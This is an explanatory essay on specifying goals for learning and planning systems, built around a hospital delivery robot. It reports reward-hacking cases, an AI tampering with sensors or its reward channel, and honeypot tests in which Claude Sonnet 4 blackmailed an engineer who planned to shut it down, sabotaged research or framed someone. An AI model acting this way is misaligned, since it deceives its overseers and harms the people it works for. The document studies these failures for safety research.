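Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the rewards in detail, often by writing to the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher score.

A reward function can easily score a crash above staying parked. In Knox's illustration, a car that gets +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for a crash totals 3, while a parked car gets 0. One published reward function gave a car $(v-40)/40$ points per step, where $v$ is its speed in kilometres per hour, and subtracted 10 for a collision. At 80 kilometres per hour the car got one point per step, so ten steps offset the collision penalty.

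The researchers then calculated break-even collision rates, as in the one-in-six calculation, and compared them with accident figures for human drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car.

One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. The check also does not show that the trained cars crashed this often, because a completed trip could still earn more than a crash. But the check takes only a few minutes by hand, and most of the rewards failed its easier version. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car drove acceptably.

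### Bonuses along the way

A reward of 10 for each delivery and nothing else is *sparse*. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and may never reach a ward, in which case it gets no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which makes the reward *dense*. Researchers call this *reward shaping*, and 13 of the 19 driving papers used it.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the medicine, which ends the trip, and an extra point for each second it spends within five metres of the ward door. Ten seconds near the door earns as much as a delivery, so the best policy is to wait there for as long as possible. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

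Rewarding movement towards the door can also fail. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a football robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball, so it keeps touching the ball and never tries to score.

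Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a *potential* $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the hospital robot, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the ward in metres. Without discounting, moving from five metres away to four earns 1, moving back costs 1, and waiting earns nothing. Over a trip of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

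$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero wherever a trip can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The robot cannot change where it started, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. This condition is easy to miss when trips can also end after a time limit. If $\Phi$ is not zero there, the robot gets credit for being close to the ward when time runs out.

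Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper give an example in which each step earns $-1$ and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$ in total, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, the same two steps earn $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as with no bonus.

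Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that breaks the rule, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends this work to describe all the changes that preserve the best policies.

The rule protects the goal, but it does not guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each state, and a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. Parr points out that a bad potential can slow learning and send the robot exploring in the wrong places. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*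 found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with ordinary shaping, although the results depended much less on how large the designer made the bonuses.

Many designers still use ordinary bonuses. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the driving papers that used shaping, and none separated the bonuses from the true reward. One reward penalised changing lanes. That penalty is usually sensible, but it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

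### Tasks that no reward expresses

For some tasks, no choice of features and weights works. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function of the usual form, in which the reward depends only on the current step.

A version of one of their examples fits the hospital. Suppose the robot goes up once and comes down once on each round, and the hospital wants it to use a different lift each way, in either order, to spread the wear. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the rewards for going up in lift A or lift B, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the rewards for coming down. Both acceptable plans should score higher than both unacceptable ones. But

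$$(u_A + d_B) + (u_B + d_A) = (u_A + d_A) + (u_B + d_B)$$

The acceptable plans are on the left and the unacceptable ones on the right. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The designer could get round this by adding a memory of the last lift to the robot's state and rewarding it for using the other one. Or the designer could choose an order, say up in A and down in B, and reward that. The lift example is impossible only because the hospital wants to leave the order open. This makes the result less damaging than it may sound, although much of the reason for giving a machine a goal is to leave choices to it.

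Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They give an efficient method that finds a reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise, but it needs a complete description of the environment. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward that is right for one hospital may be wrong for the next. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks at three more kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that require caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, the robot would have a modal task if it had to always keep a way back to the pharmacy open, whether or not it used it.

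### Thirty experts and four numbers

A suitable reward function can be hard to find even when one exists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward function made up of only four numbers. The participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. All had worked on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

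The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent, a program that moves around the grid, can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, but at each later step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. A run lasts 200 steps, and the agent's true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

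Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train as many agents as they wanted within about an hour, and the ten best entries won $10 each.

A simple, correct reward function would give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards, and on average they tried about four different reward functions.

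The researchers checked each final reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's true score with the best possible score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47 per cent did. The designers knew that the food and water could be in any two corners, so the other 53 per cent of the rewards had failed to encode the task.

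The researchers' main explanation is that participants judged each state by itself. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

We can see why by adding up the rewards when the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. Suppose the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then gets thirsty and walks back. It earns about $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$ on the way out and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4, if constant drinking keeps the agent from getting thirsty. Most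 trips would also go worse than this one, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is only about 39 per cent.

Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent ranked states in this way at some point, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. The algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step may outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach. Ranking states is natural, since each number describes a state, but it leaves out this accumulation.

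The study also found that participants *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them to a particular algorithm or its settings. The researchers took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was right for at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One person's discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, compared with about 1,000 for the final reward.

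This definition of overfitting is fairly broad, because a loss with any one of three algorithms counts, even one the participant had not chosen. The researchers' computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the true score each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 with 0.99.

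So a reward tuned by trial and error may stop working when an engineer changes the training software, even though the goal is the same. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. However, their results come from a single toy task with a known true score, and the hospital has no such score to check a reward against. Trial and error is also common outside the study, and 22 of 24 practitioners in a separate survey had used it for their most recent reward.

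### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

If experts do this badly with four numbers, people without training might do better by stating a goal directly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a video of a robot doing a task, such as moving a suitcase, then specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour. To state a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while a given fact was true.

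| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that marked facts becoming false, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| One task, scores for facts only, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, the most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. People ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Including the same condition in a reward does less harm, because the robot can collect points for picking up the suitcase and still deliver it. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, because a reward that allowed behaviours besides the one in the video counted as correct, while an incomplete goal did not. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, most of the difference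 between goals and rewards disappeared.

Participants still preferred goals. About 87 per cent found them easier to specify, and specifying them took 82 seconds on average, against 149 for rewards. On a scale of effort from 0 to 20, goals averaged 9.4 and rewards 12.7. A separate group predicted what a robot would do from its objective, and was right 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with rewards.

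The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Rani and colleagues used tasks with six or seven facts and no element of chance, and a reward had to reproduce one behaviour in one setting. Booth and colleagues' experts also did well when the layout was easy. Their rewards failed when the layout changed, which Rani and colleagues did not test in their 2025 study. Participants in that study also never had to weigh a delivery against a risk of hitting someone, and the numbers in a reward matter most in such trade-offs. The 2025 study does give some reason to doubt that goals are easier to get right just because people like them more.

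### Comparing rewards before training

Designers would make fewer mistakes if they could check a reward without training a robot on it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a tool for this. A person who knows the task watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each pair. The tool computes the return of every run under the proposed reward and counts how often the higher return goes to the run that the person picked. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree and there are no ties, the *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

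$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. With 12 agreements and 3 disagreements it is 0.6.

Eleven practitioners used video clips of a simulated spacecraft to tune the eight weights in a reward for landing it. All of them could see the returns for each pair of clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other group's rewards (p = 0.042). The six also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

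The researchers therefore also had a program learn the reward, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two runs, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result responds to a difference in return. On three standard simulated tasks, including the spacecraft, this did at least as well as the usual way of learning a reward from preferences. In a racing simulator, it reproduced different driving styles more distinctly. (Other tools have a language model write the reward, but most of these need a training run for every attempt, which Muslimani and colleagues considered too slow for an interactive study.)

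A high coefficient shows only that the reward ranks the runs a person compared much as that person does. The hospital reward of +10, 0 and −50 would score a perfect 1 with anyone who compared a delivery, a robot standing still and a collision, because it ranks all three correctly. To find the mistake, someone must also compare risks, such as standing still against a trip with a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. Knox recommends asking people for preferences about both definite outcomes and risks.

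## Making the goal refer to the world: sensors, concepts and plain language

A reward of 10 for each delivery only works if the robot can detect when it has made one. The robot cannot observe medicine on the ward as directly as it observes its own battery level. It has a scanner, so the designer would probably count a delivery each time the scanner reads the right label. But the scanner could read the right label without any medicine reaching the ward, because the box is empty or the label has come off in the drawer.

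### The apricot and the reward button

*Environmental goals*, an article in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), illustrates this gap with an AI meant to put an apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room, and an observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as only a real apricot makes the observer press the button, an AI that learns to get the reward also learns to put apricots on plates.

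A more capable AI would have other options. It could make fake apricots that fool the observer, take over the button, change what the button sends, or feed a signal straight into its own reward channel. In each case, it would get the reward without giving anyone an apricot.

A goal is *environmental* if it concerns the state of the world, and *sensory* if it concerns the system's own inputs. Suppose the hospital robot is running late and has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the ward and scanning the box there by nine. It could instead scan now a spare copy of the label on the pharmacy counter, with a 99 per cent chance of a clean reading. If the goal is sensory, with a score of 1 for a scan by nine, going to the ward is worth 0.8 and scanning the spare label is worth 0.99, so the robot stays in the pharmacy. If the goal is environmental, with a score of 1 for medicine on the ward by nine,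 going to the ward is still worth 0.8 but scanning the spare label is worth 0, so the robot goes to the ward.

A rule about sensor readings has no such gap in its definition. "When the scanner reads a ward's label, ring the bell" refers to a reading, which the robot has. Ringing the bell for a mislabelled box still helps nobody, so both robots rely on the assumption that a scanned label means medicine is at the door. The line-follower does not look for ways to produce readings, so its assumption usually fails only when somebody else makes a mistake. The goal-directed robot compares every action its model contains, including some that would make the assumption false.

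### More sensors, and training against tampering

An obvious remedy is to add sensors, but their data can fit an unintended goal as well as the intended one. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a system whose task is to put food in a room. Its designers could train it with a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. The resulting data would fit the goal of putting food in the room, but they would fit equally well the goal of putting something there that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to the camera and the person.

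Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding sensors will work for highly capable systems, which could find ways to fool all the sensors at once. A scale in the ward's medicine cupboard might well be enough for a much less capable system, such as a robot with wheels and a drawer.

Designers can also train the system on examples of cheating. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a hypothetical system that learns to build bridges using a classifier, a program that sorts examples into "bridge" and "not a bridge". The system could get the classifier to output "bridge" by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can label some videos as "not a bridge" but cannot list every trick in advance. The problem gets worse if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

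Arbital proposes a toy problem as a test that any solution should pass. The environment has variables $E_1$ to $E_n$, and $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. During training, the experimenter restricts the system's actions so that only $E_1$ to $E_m$ can change, and the reward $R$ equals $E_1$. The experimenter then lifts the restriction. The system can now get a reward even when $E_1 = 0$ by changing some of the other variables, which is easier than placing an apricot. For the hospital robot, this is like training it with only wheels and then fitting an arm that can peel labels off boxes. Arbital predicts that ordinary training methods will produce a system that first learns to place apricots and later switches to the easier rewards, though nobody had run the experiment when the article was written.

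One possible solution uses a second signal, $Q$, which indicates when the system has got a reward by a fake method. The experimenter widens the system's range of action several times with $Q$ switched on, then switches $Q$ off and keeps widening the range. If the training has worked, the system will avoid new fakes without any warning. The system must also get better at placing apricots as its options grow, or a system that had stopped learning would pass the test. And it must eventually be able to interfere with every sensor, or it could pass by learning to maximise the one sensor it could not touch.

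Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought this approach worth trying but added to the article that the system might learn only to avoid interfering with the reward itself. If a visitor started tampering with the button, he would have more hope for a system that had learned to care about the cause of the signal, because it might keep producing apricots.

### Scoring predicted states

Demski describes a different remedy, which changes what the planner scores. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the rewards it will receive and picks the action with the highest expected total. The mechanism that produces the rewards is part of the future it predicts, so breaking that mechanism can look like a good plan. The alternative is to build a scoring function into the planner and apply it, as it is now, to the states that the model predicts:

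$$\max_a \, \mathbb{E}_M[\,R_{\text{later}} \mid a\,] \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_M[\,U_{\text{now}}(w_{\text{later}}) \mid a\,]$$

where $w$ is the state of the world. Suppose the robot considers rewiring its scanner to report twelve deliveries. Its model predicts a state in which the scanner reports twelve deliveries and all twelve boxes are still in the pharmacy. The left-hand formula gives this plan 12 points. The right-hand formula gives it none, because $U_{\text{now}}$ counts boxes on wards. The designer does not have to foresee the rewiring or train the robot against it.

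This removes the reason to tamper with the scoring mechanism, but the designer still has to say what $U$ measures. If $U$ is the staff's satisfaction with the morning's deliveries, misleading the staff scores well. Demski calls this the hard problem of *wireheading*. (Wireheading means that a system gets its reward by manipulating whatever supplies the reward. Tampering with the scanner is the easy version.)

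Taylor and colleagues write that a designer who wants to build a system that learns $U$ from evidence must supply a way of representing states of the world, a starting set of possible utility functions with a probability for each, and a model of how those functions relate to what the system observes. They credit Everitt and Hutter with progress on the last item. In some cases, a system can treat its reward signal as evidence about $U$ instead of as success itself. The designer must still represent the world in a way that includes whatever the goal is about.

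### Finding the goal's concepts in a learned model

If an engineer writes the robot's world model by hand, it can contain a variable for each box and its location. A learned model usually represents a state as a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "medicine". The designer can show the robot examples, but the robot receives these through its sensors too. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of teaching an AI what a strawberry is by holding strawberries up to a webcam. The teacher wants the AI to learn that a strawberry is one of the nearby causes of the image, but the AI might learn that a strawberry is a certain pattern of pixels. If it learns the pattern, a photograph of a strawberry taped over the webcam will satisfy its goal.

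Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to pick out the cause. Somebody puts a real sandwich in the room, and the designer records the state $G$ that the system's model assigns to the situation. A function $\phi$ compresses each state into a few numbers, and the system scores a state by how close it is to $G$:

$$U(s) = -\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(G) \rVert$$

The method depends on choosing a good $\phi$. They suggest training it to keep whatever helps to predict future observations, including what the system would see if it acted differently. Suppose $\phi$ consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the camera shows a sandwich now and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it would still show one after moving to the side and 0 if not. With a real sandwich, $\phi$ is $(1,1)$, the same as for $G$, so $U = 0$. With a sandwich printed on paper, it is $(1,0)$, so $U = -1$. The real sandwich scores higher,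 even though both look the same from the camera's current position.

The method fails against what Ring and Orseau call a *delusion box*. The system unplugs its camera and scale, then plugs in a simulation that responds to every action as a room with a sandwich would. Now $\phi$ is $(1,1)$ again and $U = 0$. Taylor and colleagues admit that it is unclear why a system would build a virtual world when it could make a sandwich, but they think it would be more likely to do so if the task were very difficult.

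Taylor and colleagues suggest a tentative repair, which they present as something to formalise and study. Just before the system plugs itself in, it can still back out and see an empty room, so $\phi$ should be something like $(0,0)$. One step later $\phi$ is $(1,1)$, a jump of about 1.4. If the designer requires $\phi$ to change slowly, it can't make this jump, so the simulated sandwich has to stay far from the real one. But a limit strict enough to prevent the jump might also cause trouble when something good happens suddenly, such as a person walking in with a sandwich.

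*Stable Pointers to Value II* raises a problem that would remain even with a perfect model of the world. Suppose a system learns its model purely by predicting well, and separately trains a classifier on the model's states, using examples that people labelled. The system can now reject tricks that nobody showed it, because no bridge exists in the predicted state. But the data fit another hypothesis at least as well as the right one, namely that "building a bridge" means the particular situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system.

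If staff label 500 of the hospital robot's recorded deliveries and get three wrong, the intended concept conflicts with three labels, while "whatever the staff labelled as a delivery" fits all 500. More examples don't help, because any label the staff give fits the bad hypothesis by definition. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses might still choose the intended one, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

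Demski suggests having people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. They could, for instance, classify invented cases from worlds where nobody labels anything. A delivery in such a world would count under the intended concept but not under the bad one. Judging the hypotheses requires the system to describe its learned concepts in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

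### When the model's concepts change

A learned model may also stop using the concepts that define its goal. The robot's model might at first represent medicine as labelled boxes, and the goal might be to have the right box on each ward. After a year of data, the model might instead track doses, temperatures and expiry dates, because these better predict which deliveries the nurses will send back. The goal would then refer to boxes, which the model no longer represents. AI safety researchers call this an *ontological crisis*, where "ontology" means the set of things that a model treats as existing.

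Demski's solution is to relearn the goal each time the model changes. The designer keeps the original labelled examples, and the system trains a new classifier to match those labels. The robot then has a goal about doses that agrees with the old goal about boxes on every recorded delivery.

Relearning is limited by what the old examples cover. If every box in the recordings stayed cold, "the right dose is on the ward" and "the right dose is on the ward and cold enough to use" fit the examples equally well, and the hospital would need new labels to tell them apart. The line-follower avoids this problem because its rule about stopping within half a metre refers to a distance reading, whose meaning the robot never revises, but it also never learns that warm medicine is useless.

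### Stating the goal in words

A *language model*, a system trained to predict text, learns concepts such as "medicine", "ward" and "late" from what people have written. A designer can therefore say "get every ward its medicine by nine" without locating any of these concepts in a list of numbers. The model will usually also account for conditions the designer left out, such as not waking the patients.

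This looks like a solution to a problem that MIRI's researchers had described for years. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things that nobody would think to list. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar point with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

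In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had weakened this older case. He separated the problem of writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of getting an AI to maximise that function. In his reading, MIRI's researchers had thought both were hard. Soares, for example, had said that most of the critical work lay in designing a way for AI to learn values and in connecting the result correctly to the part that chooses actions.

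Barnett claimed that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get a reasonable answer in text. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He thought its answers made it different from an AI that understands human values but might lie about them or stay silent. A programmer could use such a model's answers as the objective function, which would nearly solve the problem of writing one. A year later, Barnett put the point more simply, saying that people had worried an AI would follow an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" to a disastrous literal extreme, but that current language models usually do what the user means.

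### Understanding a goal and being directed at it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because the more complex they are, the more a designer has to build into the system's goals. He considers building all of that into the goals much harder than getting the system to predict it.

Another commenter condensed Barnett's argument into a short program that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett agreed that this was a reasonable summary. A critic replied that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would solve part of the problem. Barnett's defenders said the comparison was unfair because a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and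 use all the information that system has.

The defenders seem right about the telephone, because a planner built around a language model can check thousands of candidate plans against "would the ward sister object to this?" and a switchboard can't. But the program still has to use the answers. A robot could correctly predict that the ward sister would object and take the patients' lift anyway, if its choices depend on something else. Critics of Barnett therefore ask for a specific way to use the model's knowledge to control what the system does.

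There is also reason to expect an AI to learn how the world works more easily than it learns the right goal, because failed predictions reveal errors in its world model but not in its goal. Designers can address this by adding examples of good and bad conduct to the training data, so that training also penalises wrong choices. This should work for conduct that the examples cover. The disagreement is mostly about situations that differ from the examples, where the system may turn out to have learned a different goal from the one its designers trained it to pursue.

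Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, thought that current language models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty is getting powerful systems to do so robustly, without also pursuing something else, in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats following instructions on "safe inputs" as the first of four steps towards good conduct on "dangerous inputs", where an AI that went against its developers could succeed.

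Barnett's argument is strongest for ordinary tasks. Few people now need to tell a language model that a mother should get out of a fire alive, and this saves the designer of the hospital robot a great deal of work. The argument is much weaker evidence about the second problem, which Barnett mostly set aside.

Stating the goal in plain language does not close the gap between sensors and the world either. A language model asked whether the morning's deliveries went well has to judge from a description. If that description comes from the scanner's log, twelve labels scanned on the pharmacy counter may look like twelve deliveries.

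### Rules and reasons in training documents

AI companies now write long documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build products on the company's models, and developers' instructions above users'. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a developer or user can change. It also includes many example conversations.

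Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and character it wants Claude models to have. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new version as teaching the model how to think as well as what to do. The constitution differs from OpenAI's Model Spec partly in emphasis, since the Model Spec explains many of its rules and the constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions.

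A hospital could tell its robot never to use the patients' lift, and could also explain that staff may need it at any moment for a patient in a bed. The explanation helps if that lift is the only way to bring an urgent drug to a ward and no bed is waiting, because the robot can then make an exception. But the robot could also wrongly conclude that no bed is waiting. The rule without exceptions is easier to check, since a technician only has to watch the lift door.

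Neither document works like a planner's objective. A planner computes a score from its objective each time it chooses, whereas a constitution affects a model mainly through the training data and grading that people and other models produce from it. A constitution is more like a customer's written requirement, which the trained model is an attempt to meet. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make training more likely to produce good values, and experiments can test this.

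### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran such experiments at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios, called *honeypots*, that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other scenarios offer chances to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

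The researchers think the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and almost never involved using tools to act. In a situation this training did not cover, the model seems to have continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. One piece of evidence is that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

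They first tried the direct remedy of training the model on about 10,000 new scenarios that resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. They then made a version in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. They got these responses by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. In a third, quite different dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

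| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

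The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the most informative, because the AI refuses to misbehave in both sets of examples and the main difference is how much it explains its reasons. The result held when all the data sets had the same number of examples. The model trained on the advice data did as well as the one trained on the largest set of similar scenarios, with a small fraction of the text, and did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour.

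The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

In another set of experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of these texts was written to resemble the honeypots. Training on a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different training set-up, so they are not directly comparable with the 22 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the content of its specification so that it generalises better from later alignment training.

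These results suggest that behaviour isn't always easier to specify than goals. The 10,000 demonstrations specified behaviour by example, but they barely changed what the model did in very similar scenarios. Explaining the aim worked much better. However, the explanation was still delivered by training on text, which doesn't guarantee that the model adopts the reasons it learns to write. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

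Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training environments encourage that. They tested a limited set of situations and cannot fully explain why the documents work better than conversations with the same content. They also describe how a narrow fix can produce misleading test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

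Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is consistent with the May experiments, in which training directly on scenarios like the tests generalised poorly, while the advice data and the constitution documents generalised better. But it suggests that methods like the advice data had not solved the problem of poor generalisation seven months later.

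Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a model's stated reasons may become a less reliable guide to why it acted. As with a changed collision penalty, an engineer who rewrites a sentence in a constitution has to retrain the model to see the effect, then test the model in situations unlike the training data.

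## Building a system that plans and learns towards a goal

Even with a well-written goal, a delivery robot needs a world model, a search method to find actions that lead to the goal, and some way to notice when a plan has stopped working, none of which the line-follower needs.

### One delivery

Suppose it is 8:30 and a ward on the third floor needs a box of painkillers by nine. The robot's model contains a list of facts, such as "the robot is in the pharmacy" and "the main lift works", and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. To ride the main lift to the third floor, the robot must be at the ground-floor lift and the lift must work. Afterwards, the robot is on the third floor and no longer at the ground-floor lift. Planning researchers call this notation *STRIPS*, after a program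 from around 1970.

The planner tries sequences of actions in the model until one ends with the box on the ward. It finds a short one: load the box, drive to the main lift, ride up, drive to the ward, hand over the box.

The lift doors stay shut. The robot can treat this as a failure only if somebody has given it a time limit. If the lift arrives within 90 seconds on 95 per cent of trips, a 90-second limit makes the robot give up on a working lift about once in twenty trips. Waiting out a ten-minute limit would use a third of the time before the deadline.

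When the time limit runs out, the robot has to change its model as well as its plan. If "the main lift works" stays on the list of facts, the planner will produce the same plan again and the robot will wait another 90 seconds. Once the robot removes that fact, the planner searches from the robot's current position and finds a route that uses the service lift.

If the box still arrives late, the model may have been wrong about the lift, the search may have missed a quicker route, or the time limit may have been too long. The line-follower would have been late too, but its engineer would have had fewer possible causes to check.

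### The cost of finding a plan

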